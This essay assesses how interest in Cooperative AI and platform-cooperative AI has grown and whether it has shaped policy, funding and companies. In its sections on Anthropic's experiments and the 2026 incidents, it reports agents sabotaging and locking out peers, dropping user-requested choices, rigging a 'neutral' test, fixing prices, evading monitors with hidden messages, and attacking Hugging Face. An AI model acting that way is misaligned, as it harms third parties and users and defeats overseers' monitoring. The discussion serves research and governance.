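Italian co-ops have meanwhile kept the older name. In Co-operative News' *Co-operative AI* (2026), published on 13 November, Piero Ingrosso and Francesca Ottolenghi report on an international Co-operative AI Bootcamp. The subheading gives the location as Milan, but the text gives it as Rome. They call the bootcamp and a wider Cooperative AI programme the first steps towards a global initiative to bring co-op values into every stage of making and using AI.

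Ingrosso is president of Fondazione Pico, a foundation linked to Legacoop, one of Italy's main co-op federations. He had already used the name for another project, according to Key4biz's *Legacoop, Coopfond e Fondazione Pico lanciano INDICOO*. Indicoo is a free service in which an AI agent advises people on starting a co-op, using material that experts have checked. When the agent can't answer a question, it passes the person to a human adviser.

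This project is more modest than the Solidarity Stack, but a federation can carry it out with its existing staff and knowledge. It also fits the PCC's idea that Cooperative AI should strengthen cooperation, because it could help create new co-ops. Whether it meets the demand for co-ownership depends on who controls the model behind the agent.

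## How much has interest grown, and why?

Researchers, funders and companies are much more interested in interacting AI agents than they were in 2020, but no one has a good measure of the increase. It is even less clear how much of this interest has gone to Cooperative AI under that name. Most available figures come from organisations that run the events or award the money, and they benefit from seeming to lead a growing field.

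### Papers and citations

There seems to be no published count of papers that use the term "cooperative AI". A rise in the raw count would overstate the growth in interest, because AI research as a whole has grown so fast. Suppose the number of AI papers published each year rises from 10,000 to 30,000 over a few years, while the number on cooperative AI rises from 20 to 80. The number on cooperative AI has quadrupled, but its share of all AI papers has risen by only a third, from 0.2% to 0.27%. Forty of the 60 extra papers would have appeared even if the topic had only kept pace with the rest of AI.

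*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), a history of research on web agents, reports shares of the literature instead of raw counts. It notes that a search for "agentic AI" misses earlier work because the term became common only in late 2023. A search for "cooperative AI" would likewise find almost nothing from before 2020, although researchers had studied the subject for decades.

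The search would also find papers on other subjects. *CooperBench* (2026), for example, tested how well AI coding agents work as teammates and found that agents working together did much worse than one agent with the same total workload. Because the agents were teammates on a shared job, this result mostly concerns the older technical meaning of cooperation. The search would also find some papers about co-ops.

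A fair count would therefore involve reading a sample of the search results. Suppose a search finds 400 papers in one year and 800 two years later. A researcher reads 100 from each year and finds that 30 of the first group and 20 of the second are about the field. This gives estimates of 120 and 160 papers, so the field has grown by about a third while the search results have doubled. The researcher would still have to divide each estimate by the total number of AI papers that year, and to search separately for work that uses other names for the field.

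Google Scholar and similar services count citations of the founding paper by Dafoe and colleagues. A running total can only go up, so the number of new citations each year, as a share of all AI papers, would better show whether interest is growing. The total also counts a brief mention the same as a test of one of the founders' proposals, though a test would be better evidence of their influence. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), for example, mentions the paper briefly as a precedent for the idea that AI abilities may be spread across many systems.

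### People, applications and money

Counting authors exaggerates growth because research teams have become larger. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), the average AI paper had 2.5 authors in 2000–2004 and 4.5 in 2020–2024. The same number of papers would therefore list 80% more names in the later period.

Estimates of full-time staff avoid this problem but involve a lot of guesswork. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the whole AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, including 600 in technical research. The same author estimated 400 in 2022, but part of the increase comes from counting more organisations in the later estimate. The author also calculated that technical staff had grown by 21% a year. That figure may be too low because it assumes that each organisation has always had its present number of staff, so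 Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010.

That analysis has no separate figure for cooperative AI, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, comes closer to providing one. It lists 12 research outputs on the theory of aligning multiple AI systems and another 12 on tools for doing so. The reviewers estimated that about 10 full-time equivalents worked on the theory and 10 to 15 on the tools. Several people, including Hammond, Conitzer and Oesterheld, appear under both headings, so the total is probably below 25. That would be about 4% of the 600 technical researchers in the other estimate.

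These numbers are very rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, and a reader reported three apparently invented titles in another part of the survey. The two headings also leave out most work on AI that helps people cooperate. The numbers do suggest that the specialist field was still tiny in 2025, but they can't show how fast it was growing. That would take several years of estimates under the same headings.

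Applications are a better guide to demand than event places, which mainly depend on the organisers' capacity, though more generous terms also attract more applicants. CAIF received 35% more applications for its second round of PhD fellowships than for its first, but it had also added a few awards towards living costs. Its summer school shrank from over 65 people in 2025 to 45 in 2026, which doesn't show that interest fell. The number of people CAIF turned away each year would be much more informative.

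The field's money depends on the decisions of a few funders. CAIF started with one donor's promise of $15 million, while several organisations backed the June 2026 funding call for up to $10 million, so the number of large funders has grown. Counting these funders' grants would still miss some research, such as *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), which the US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation supported. That paper cites both the founding paper and CAIF's 2025 report on multi-agent risks.

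### Agents that work for different people

The most likely cause of growing interest in cooperative AI is the spread of AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* argues that companies will adopt agents to gain an advantage over their competitors, and that these agents will then have to deal with one another.

Meetings between AI agents can increase much faster than the number of agents. If one business in ten uses an agent to negotiate, and businesses meet at random, both sides will use agents in about 1% of negotiations. If half of all businesses use them, the figure will be 25%, so a fivefold rise in adoption leads to 25 times as many meetings between agents. A problem that seemed theoretical can therefore become practical quite suddenly.

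But many multi-agent systems have only one owner. Anthropic built a research tool in which a lead agent directs several others, because a group can follow many lines of inquiry at once. Tomašev and colleagues say that developers mostly build multi-agent systems to improve performance and handle larger problems. This creates interest in teamwork between agents, which companies would have paid for without the Cooperative AI field.

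The field's central problem arises when agents represent people with different interests, such as a buyer and a seller. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) describes a project on this problem, led by the psychologist Sydney Levine and the economic psychologist Michael Muthukrishna. They point out that people acting in good faith still cause traffic jams and bank runs, and they want to learn which norms and institutions from human societies would help. The centre calls existing research in the area "cooperative AI", so the term has spread at least somewhat beyond CAIF.

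### Google DeepMind's "patchwork" AGI

Large AI companies used to publish very little on the dangers of interacting agents. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put none in the multi-agent safety category. Each paper could go in only one category, so some may still have touched on the subject, and DeepMind had published other work on multi-agent systems. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect the companies to gain much more reason to study multi-agent safety.

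Google DeepMind published "Distributional AGI Safety" in December 2025, 17 months after that period ended. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents, none of which is generally intelligent. In their example, no agent can produce a financial report alone, so the agent given the task asks a second to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them.

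Tomašev and colleagues think economics could favour networks of specialised agents, because using the most powerful model for every task is expensive. Common standards for communication between agents would make these networks even cheaper. The danger is that a network could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, since developers mostly test one system at a time. The researchers suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems their members can't solve alone. Their hypothesis will matter less if single models become both cheap and good at everything, but they expect specialised models to keep some price advantage.

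They propose letting agents trade in markets cut off from the open internet and real financial systems. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which they build on, calls these markets "sandbox economies" and classifies them by whether someone designed them and how easily transactions can cross their borders. The market's rules would be the first of four layers of protection. The others are the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation.

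The case for four layers depends on their failing for different reasons. If each layer misses one harmful action in ten, and the failures are unrelated, the four together will miss one in 10,000. If all four have the same weakness, they may still miss one in ten. This is a serious problem if copies of one model do both the trading and the monitoring.

Google DeepMind's paper is good evidence of continuing interest but weaker evidence that interest has spread, since DeepMind researchers helped found the field.

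### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's work is better evidence that interest has spread, although the company had some connection with the field because its chief executive was a CAIF trustee until March 2025. Its paper *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published on 13 August 2026, describes several experiments with groups of Claude agents.

In one Anthropic experiment, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite a program in a different language, at first without knowing about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and lock them out. Together they produced a bad result even though each was following its instructions.

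The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The losers accepted the result and abandoned the languages their users had asked for, though the users might reasonably have wanted to be consulted. One agent had also looked for a test that would seem neutral while favouring its own language.

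In another experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory, if every seller charges 14 for something that costs them 10, any one of them can take all the customers by charging 13.99, so competition pushes the price down towards 10. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

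Anthropic also tested whether groups of four agents could combine what they knew. Suppose a group is choosing between two job candidates. Everyone knows the same three points in favour of Ann, and each member privately knows a different point in favour of Ben. Each member sees three points for Ann and one for Ben, but together they know three for Ann and four for Ben. On problems like this, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

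Agents built on the same model also tended to make the same mistakes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Anthropic acknowledges that agents from different companies would probably behave less uniformly.

These results bear on the founders' claim that cooperative intelligence probably won't come as a by-product of other AI research. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't naturally follow from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent, but its results are more mixed. Mythos 5 was the best model at both making truces and pooling information, so some cooperative skills seem to improve as models get better. But the more capable Mythos models often locked out the other agents before making peace, and greater skill at reaching agreements wouldn't by itself stop agents from fixing prices.

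Company interest also has limits, and may not yet extend to routine testing when a product is released. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, found few tests of interacting agents in system cards, the documents in which companies report a model's abilities and risks. The only ones he names are Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

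### The incidents of 2026

In early August 2026 the public learned of two incidents in which AI agents had coordinated without permission. OpenAI researchers described how a group of the company's agents had communicated secretly during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during testing, and that copies of the model had coordinated across test runs.

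Anderson discusses these cases alongside one that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to different Claude agents. The hackers organised those agents deliberately, but in the two later cases the agents coordinated where their developers expected them to work independently.

Anderson, who works for the foundation that published the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, writes that "none of this was unanticipated", because the report had warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member had. The warning was correct and came before the incidents, but it was also very broad. The report covers miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which include most things that can go wrong between agents.

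It is also uncertain how much the agents at OpenAI influenced one another. Some agents justified continuing the attack by pointing out that others were taking part, and some used techniques that others had shared. But Anderson notes that an agent probably wouldn't have found the hidden message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the test. Researchers could learn more by repeating the task safely in a closed simulation, with and without a way for agents to communicate. If agents misbehaved just as often alone, the incident would mainly be a reason to study the alignment of individual agents.

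The incidents will probably attract more people to the subject, but they came too late to explain most of the growth so far. The $10 million funding call opened in June, almost two months before the disclosures. The Google DeepMind paper is older, and Anthropic published its experiments only eight days after OpenAI's talk, so it had almost certainly begun them before the talk. The November 2025 case could have influenced the funders, though. In an early sign of the later incidents' effect, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, from October 2026, cites an investigation by two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, into the Hugging Face attack.

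### Why did co-ops become interested?

The cooperative movement's interest in AI is harder to measure. The organisers' accounts of the Istanbul conference give the number of countries but not the number of people. They expected more than 160 participants in Bangkok a year later, fewer than the several hundred who attended Scholz's 2009 conference on digital labour. But the 2009 conference covered a broader subject and took place in New York, so a single attendance figure is a poor measure of interest.

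The United Nations made 2025 the International Year of Cooperatives, which gave co-ops a good occasion to discuss new subjects and seek publicity. The Istanbul conference took place that November. But the Platform Cooperativism Consortium (PCC) had already been moving towards AI for about two years, and it would probably have held a conference in 2025 anyway, because Scholz and his colleagues had held one on platform co-ops almost every year since November 2015. The PCC also planned the Bangkok conference for after the UN year.

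Concern about who owns AI better explains the PCC's change of direction. Scholz had objected to concentrated ownership of online platforms since 2014, but ChatGPT made the concern more urgent by showing how many organisations might come to depend on a few companies' models.

This explains the interest of activists and scholars better than that of ordinary co-ops, most of which probably care more about using AI than about owning it. Organisers could learn more by asking participants why they came and whether their co-op had spent any money on AI it would own. If most had only bought subscriptions to commercial products, discussion of AI ownership would have grown more than ownership itself.

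### Multi-agent safety or Cooperative AI?

Much of the new interest appears under names other than Cooperative AI. The Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Anthropic's article on its experiments mentions neither Cooperative AI nor CAIF. It does end by calling for better ways to design interactions between agents, which is close to what the founders meant by institutions.

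The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has partly changed its own language too. A September 2024 post on its blog is titled "Cooperative AI and Governance", while a September 2026 memo there is about "Multi-Agent AI Governance". CAIF still uses "Cooperative AI" for its summer schools and fellowships. It seems to keep the original name for recruiting researchers and to prefer "multi-agent AI", which is more widely understood, when it writes about policy and risk.

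Multi-agent safety overlaps with Cooperative AI, but its researchers want to prevent harm, while the founders of Cooperative AI also wanted agents to find benefits they would otherwise miss. If two companies' agents never made a deal that would have helped both companies, because neither trusted the other, a Cooperative AI researcher would see a failure where a safety researcher might see nothing wrong. Work on helping agents find such benefits doesn't automatically gain from fear of rogue agents, and the funders of the June 2026 call mostly excluded research on making agents better at cooperating.

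Not all interest in multi-agent safety is therefore interest in Cooperative AI. The founders and CAIF helped to name and organise a subject that companies now have their own reasons to study. A survey could measure how far the two groups of researchers overlap by asking people who publish on multi-agent safety whether they had read the founding paper before they chose their topic, and whether they also work on helping agents reach good agreements. If many answered no to both questions, that would be evidence that multi-agent safety had grown largely independently of Cooperative AI.

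## Have the two communities influenced policy or companies?

Both communities want to affect decisions, and both have claimed some success. Such claims are easy to make, because anyone who advises enough officials will eventually see one of them do something similar to what they recommended. A fair test of influence has three parts:

1. A government, company or other body made a decision that contains the idea.
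2. The community proposed the idea first.
3. There is a link between the two, such as a citation, a consultation record or an account by someone who took part in the decision.

Influence is **shown** if a case passes all three parts. It is **plausible** if the case passes the first two and has some indirect sign of a link, such as distinctive wording. Otherwise it is **unsupported**, though it may still have happened. A meeting with officials, even senior ones, fails the first part.

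Suppose a charity asks for a register of AI agents in March, and a government creates one in October. The charity plausibly influenced the law if the law uses its unusual definition of an agent, and clearly did if the law's explanatory notes cite it. But if AI agents had stolen money from a bank in June, the government might have created a register even without the charity, so the charity's influence may have changed little.

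### The report on multi-agent risks

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", which CAIF published in February 2025, is the research field's most detailed account of what can go wrong between AI agents. Its 44 authors came from universities, safety nonprofits and companies, and seven listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation. The long author list shows wide interest in the subject, but Hammond and colleagues warn that not every author endorses every claim, and that the contents aren't necessarily the views of CAIF, its trustees or its funders.

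The report sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

**Miscoordination** happens when agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it together. The report's example is the experiment in which models trained on American and Indian driving rules failed to clear a path for an ambulance.

**Conflict** in the report means any outcome between agents with partly overlapping interests that could be better for one of them without being worse for another. Overfishing is an example. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that starts full, with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, the stock recovers every time. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tonnes grow to only 50, and the agents empty the lake in the second month. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 15 LLMs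 managed a fishery, a pasture and industrial pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time, although those models are now old.

**Collusion** is cooperation that people don't want. Many German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. In areas with two competing stations, adoption raised profit margins by 28%, for example from 10 to 12.8 cents a litre. Researchers concluded that the algorithms had probably learned not to undercut each other.

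Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, because a more capable agent may pursue its owner's interests more effectively. Collusion also endangers the many safety plans that use one AI system to check another. In one experiment the report describes, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5.

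The report also lists seven risk factors, any of which could contribute to several kinds of failure.

| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | One agent knows something the others don't | A buyer can't trust the seller of a used car, so a good car goes unsold |
| **Network effects** | A small fault spreads from agent to agent | One agent passes a malicious instruction to the next |
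| **Selection pressures** | Training or competition rewards bad behaviour | Companies keep the agents that bargain most ruthlessly |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents keep reacting to one another | In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| **Commitment and trust** | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats they can't withdraw | An automatic weapon retaliates after a false alarm |
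| **Emergent agency** | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Several models each carry out one harmless-looking step of a cyberattack |
| **Multi-agent security** | Connections between agents help attackers | Someone adds a hostile agent to a group that had been cooperating |

Hammond and colleagues recommend that developers test agents together as well as alone, and that researchers develop technical protections, such as secure ways for agents to communicate. They also recommend that both groups learn from other fields, including finance and law.

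They also suggest that governments could support tools that report and monitor incidents, which companies have little commercial reason to provide. Governments could also help competing companies test their agents together when fear of revealing commercial secrets would otherwise prevent it.

Liability is harder. Suppose agents from three companies together cause a loss of £90,000. Under joint and several liability, an existing legal rule, the victim could claim the whole amount from any one company, which could ask the other two for their shares. But the rule only helps if the companies are liable. If no developer or user could reasonably have expected the harm, the victim might get nothing.

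Some of the advice isn't ready for a regulator to use. For example, Hammond and colleagues report in one passage that increasing the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change, can obstruct collusion between algorithms. In another passage they suggest reducing it for the same purpose, citing the same study both times.

### The EU Code of Practice

The strongest case for the field's influence on public policy is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who drafted it assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

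Tilli reports that CAIF took part in the consultation on the Code and argued that it should cover multi-agent risks. Her summary doesn't include the wording CAIF proposed, but CAIF's public statements give a good idea of what it wanted. CAIF's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024) describes discussions at the foundation's June 2024 retreat, and the report on multi-agent risks came out five months before the final Code.

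| CAIF's publications | Final Code |
|---|---|
| IDs for AI agents, and tools for tracking what agents do (2024) | Suggested protections include "model identifications" and tools for monitoring incidents |
| Tests of several agents together (2024) | Companies should consider interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk |
| Miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three main failures (2025) | All three are on a list of tendencies that could make a model dangerous |
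| Secure protocols for communication between agents (2025) | Suggested protections include "specialised communication protocols" |

The first two parts of the test are fairly easy to pass, since the Code contains these ideas and CAIF had published them earlier. The wording is also an indirect sign of a link, because "collusion" is a common term in economics but is less often listed alongside miscoordination and conflict. Another is that Anka Reuel worked on both documents. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists her as a vice-chair of one of the three working groups behind the chapter, and she had a minor role in CAIF's report.

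Neither sign proves that CAIF influenced the drafters. They had many other views to consider, since the consultation received 427 submissions and a survey on the first draft received another 354, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The drafters also followed new research on AI governance, and some of these ideas had other sources. Alan Chan, the report's second author, had already published work on agent IDs, so the drafters could have found the idea without reading anything from CAIF.

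A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the matching words should count. Suppose a reader first thought there was a 20% chance that CAIF had affected the text, and that the three terms had an 80% chance of appearing if it had and a 20% chance if it hadn't. In 100 such cases, the terms would appear in 16 of the 20 that CAIF had affected and in 16 of the other 80, so the match should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 50%. A coincidence of wording can therefore make influence plausible without coming close to proving it.

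CAIF's influence on the Code is plausible, but the Code's earlier drafts could provide better evidence. If all three terms appeared before February 2025, the report can't be their source, though CAIF's consultation response still could be. If they appeared only afterwards, the case for the report would be stronger. An account from one of the drafters would be better evidence still.

Even if CAIF did influence the Code, the effect on companies may be small. The three failures are on a list of *potential* sources of risk, which companies consider when they decide what dangers a model poses. They aren't among the four risks that every company following the chapter has to address:

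- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each of these four, a company has to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. By contrast, it could consider collusion between agents and decide that this doesn't pose a systemic risk. The agent IDs and protocols are only examples of protections a company might choose.

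There is also little public sign that companies have changed how they test models. In August 2026, more than a year after the final Code came out, Anderson found few tests of interacting agents in companies' system cards. Companies that follow the Code also report to the EU's AI Office, so they may have run tests that outsiders can't see.

### Advice to governments

Government bodies have begun to publish work on multi-agent systems. The Singapore AISI report that lists "multi-agent stability" among its principles also has a section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents, which is close to what Hammond and colleagues recommended. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers similar subjects and draws on consultation with industry.

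Neither publication shows that CAIF influenced Singaporean or Australian policy. Both are advice, and a government can publish advice without acting on it. They came out in July and August 2026, when companies were already using AI agents widely and had begun to disclose serious incidents, so officials had reasons apart from CAIF to study the subject.

CAIF's report has reached at least one person who advises policymakers, though no decision has followed yet. Nugteren cites it when defining collusion in a policy brief for a fellowship at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The brief also describes an experiment in which researchers combined two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Together the models produced software with security weaknesses in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone, although neither broke its own safety rules. This result is useful to policymakers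 because a regulator who tested each model separately would have missed the problem.

The same standard applies to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment for governments. If the report used CAIF's work, CAIF would have influenced an important source of advice. To show an effect on policy, someone would still have to find a government that acted on that part.

### Access to officials

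CAIF has sought out people who make and shape policy. In December 2025 it took part in the Athens Roundtable, an AI governance conference run by the nonprofit The Future Society. The evening before, CAIF held a reception for the speakers at the House of Lords in the British Parliament, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025).

CAIF's staff then joined two private discussions with participants from government and other fields. One was about "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that every country would treat as unacceptable. The staff pointed out that several agents could cross such a line together, for example by creating a biological danger. The other was about serious incidents. The staff argued that harm could spread through networks of agents as computer worms do, so organisations would have to coordinate their reports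 and responses.

These arguments are sensible, and the audience was well chosen. But Norman and Hammond, who wrote CAIF's account, report no decision that followed. The reception in Parliament is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show that Parliament supports the host's ideas, and there is no evidence yet that the event had an effect.

CAIF's latest policy work is a memo published in September 2026, "Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance". It came out of a workshop in Paris that CAIF held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The workshop brought together 40 experts, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) gives its five areas for action:

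- **Identify** agents through standard IDs and registries, so that people can trace who is responsible.
- **Evaluate** how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude.
- **Monitor** agents continuously, with automatic ways to contain a problem.
- **Report** incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise** good behaviour through liability, insurance and the standards that buyers set.

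The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. Running a million copies of the model doesn't change that figure, so the threshold doesn't account for what the copies might do together. A threshold for multi-agent systems might depend on how many agents interact, how quickly they act or how much money they control. Each would be harder to measure than the calculations used in training, particularly when the agents belong to different companies.

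Several of the memo's proposals repeat earlier ones. CAIF had already called for agent IDs and multi-agent tests in 2024, and its staff also recommended registries, IDs and central incident reporting in Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions*. The article compared AI agents to ships, which many countries govern together under the law of the sea. Advocates often repeat their proposals, but the repetition also suggests that much remains undone. CAIF wrote in September 2026 that current governance frameworks weren't equipped for multi-agent risks. If that is right, its ideas can't have changed those frameworks much, whatever effect they had on the EU Code.

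The people CAIF thanks for comments on the memo include Joel Leibo, one of its advisers, and Zhijing Jin, a mentor on its Cape Town fellowship. Others came from outside the research field, which gives the proposals a better chance of reaching officials. CAIF's new chief executive, who came from the UK AI Security Institute, may also help. Five weeks after publication, there is no evidence yet that the memo has influenced decisions, though it is too early to expect much effect.

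### Funders and companies

The research field's clearest success has been in influencing funding. In a February 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues recommended that public and private bodies fund research on multi-agent risks. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners launched a call offering up to $10 million for such research, and named the report as one of their inspirations. This meets all three parts of the test for showing influence.

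The funding call is weaker evidence of CAIF's influence than it first appears, because CAIF was one of the partners and was partly influenced by its own report. ARIA, the British public funder, was already interested in the area, and Hammond and colleagues had cited it as an existing funder of such work. The other two papers behind the call came from ARIA and Google DeepMind, so both organisations might have paid for similar research without CAIF. The report probably had more effect on what the call covered than on these organisations' interest in the subject.

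The evidence of influence on companies' products is weaker. Google DeepMind has published research on networks of agents and Anthropic has run experiments with them, but a company can study a danger without changing what it sells. Better evidence would be, for example, a company saying that it had delayed an agent's release after a test that CAIF's researchers designed. No company is known to have said anything like this, so the claim that the communities have influenced products is unsupported.

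### The cooperative movement's work in Brazil

The Platform Cooperativism Consortium (PCC) makes its most specific claim of policy influence about Brazil. Some fellows of its research institute wrote or contributed to policy analyses for InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre. In its review of 2025, the PCC said these analyses were shaping Brazil's data protection and platform regulation. The PCC's *ICDE Fellows' Work in 2025* says only that the analyses shaped the interpretation of the rules.

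A fellow who shaped the regulation would have changed what companies must do, while one who shaped its interpretation might have persuaded a judge or an official, or only other scholars. Neither of the PCC's accounts names a law, ruling or official guideline that used the analyses, so its claim fails the first part of the test and is unsupported.

The PCC could easily give better evidence of influence by linking to a decision in which Brazil's data protection authority cited one of the analyses, if there is one. The PCC would still have to share the credit, because InternetLab published the work and might have reached the same conclusions without the fellows. Data protection is also only partly related to Cooperative AI. It can stop a company from misusing drivers' records, but it doesn't give the drivers a share in the company or its algorithms.

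The PCC's other policy work in 2025 consisted mainly of publications and talks. Its fellows contributed to reports on democratic data governance and co-op housing, and one wrote for the World Economic Forum. Scholz and Tortorici's article in the *Harvard Business Review* reached business readers. The publications and talks give the PCC's ideas a larger audience, but the PCC names no government or company that adopted them as a result.

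### Bharat Taxi and other public programmes

India's Bharat Taxi, which the PCC describes as a national co-op ride-hailing platform, may reflect the influence of platform cooperativism. Scholz had been calling for alternatives to companies like Uber since 2014, before Bharat Taxi existed.

The PCC lists Bharat Taxi among the subjects it has analysed and doesn't claim to have caused it. Indian governments had supported co-ops long before anyone proposed platform cooperativism, and drivers' complaints about commercial apps gave politicians another reason to act. The claim that the PCC influenced Bharat Taxi is unsupported without a planning document that cites the PCC or an official who says its work mattered. Even a proven link would show influence on ride-hailing policy, not on AI.

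Transkribus is a better example of public money helping to create a co-op that owns AI. However, the idea of turning it into a co-op dates from 2015, years before the PCC took up AI. The PCC has since drawn attention to Transkribus, but it can't take credit for the Commission's decision to fund it.

The movement's federations might be easier to influence than governments. The International Cooperative Alliance's Asia-Pacific branch is a partner in the PCC's Bangkok conference, so the PCC has access to part of the federation. But helping with a conference doesn't commit the alliance to any policy on AI.

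A resolution by the alliance would be a decision, and its content would show how much the alliance's position had changed. Advice to use AI responsibly would be weak evidence of the PCC's influence, because almost any business federation might give it. A commitment to put members' money into jointly owned data centres would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the alliance cited the Solidarity Stack. No such commitment is known, so the claim that the PCC has changed the alliance's AI policy is unsupported.

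The PCC's demand for a legally binding right to refuse AI will be easier to track, because it is specific and published, and anyone can check whether a legislature has passed such a law. Unions and privacy groups may want similar rights, so to show its own influence the PCC would need to keep a record of what it proposed, to whom and when.

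## How do communities like these form and gain influence?

Sociologists and political scientists have long asked why some groups of researchers or activists become established while others disappear. Depending on the theory, they attribute the difference mainly to money, meetings, expert authority or persuasive language. The two communities that use the name Cooperative AI can serve as a small test of these theories.

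### Discontent, money, recruits and framing

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat new schools of thought as something like social movements. They define such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme or set of ideas against resistance from other scientists or intellectuals. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview, gives the four conditions that Frickel and Gross think help a movement to emerge or succeed:

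- People of high status are unhappy with the main ideas of the day.
- Members can get resources such as research funding, jobs, data and prestige.
- Members have places where they can stay in contact with possible recruits.
- Members present their ideas in a way that speaks to the concerns of others in their field.

The research field's founders had high status and complained that machine learning researchers paid too much attention to pure conflict. But the resistance that Frickel and Gross's definition requires is hard to find. *Nature* published the founders' commentary five months after their first paper, and by then a donor had committed $15 million. The founders complained of neglect rather than opposition. Some opposition may have left no public record, for example if conference reviewers turned down papers on cooperation as unimportant. Without evidence of that, the field looks more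 like a proposal that influential people quickly accepted.

The cooperative movement has clearer opponents, but they are mostly companies, whereas Frickel and Gross wrote about disputes among intellectuals. The closest match to such a dispute is Scholz and Tortorici's complaint that most proposals for fairer AI avoid the question of who owns it. Frickel and Gross's theory therefore fits the scholars around the Platform Cooperativism Consortium (PCC) better than the co-ops those scholars want to recruit.

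The research field received funding early and is still active, as Frickel and Gross would expect. The movement is harder to fit to their account. Its organisers have held conferences almost every year since 2015 with help from a university and German political foundations, but co-ops that want to build AI remain short of capital. Evidently, it takes far less money to keep a set of ideas alive than to build what they describe.

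Both communities have places to recruit, but the research field keeps people in contact for longer. A doctoral student may work with a supervisor for years, whereas most people at the Istanbul conference spent four days together. However, many of the field's fellowships and one of its main laboratories exist because it had already attracted a donor, so they could be a result of its success as much as a cause.

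Framing is the hardest condition to check. The claim that appealing descriptions attract members can't be tested if the only evidence that a description appeals to people is that they joined. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) could avoid this problem with an experiment, advertising its fellowship as "Cooperative AI" to a random half of a list of university departments and as "multi-agent safety" to the other half. If one version brought in twice as many good applicants, that would be evidence that framing matters.

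None of the four conditions covers an outside change that suddenly makes a subject matter more. Yet the spread of AI agents probably increased interest in how agents interact more than the founders' efforts did, and ChatGPT probably helped turn the PCC towards AI. Frickel and Gross say that researchers must specify how a field's environment affects a movement. But *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post about their theory on the blog Understanding Society, finds little discussion of how this happens in practice. It argues that Frickel and Gross mostly list favourable conditions, when a good explanation would trace the steps from a condition to its result.

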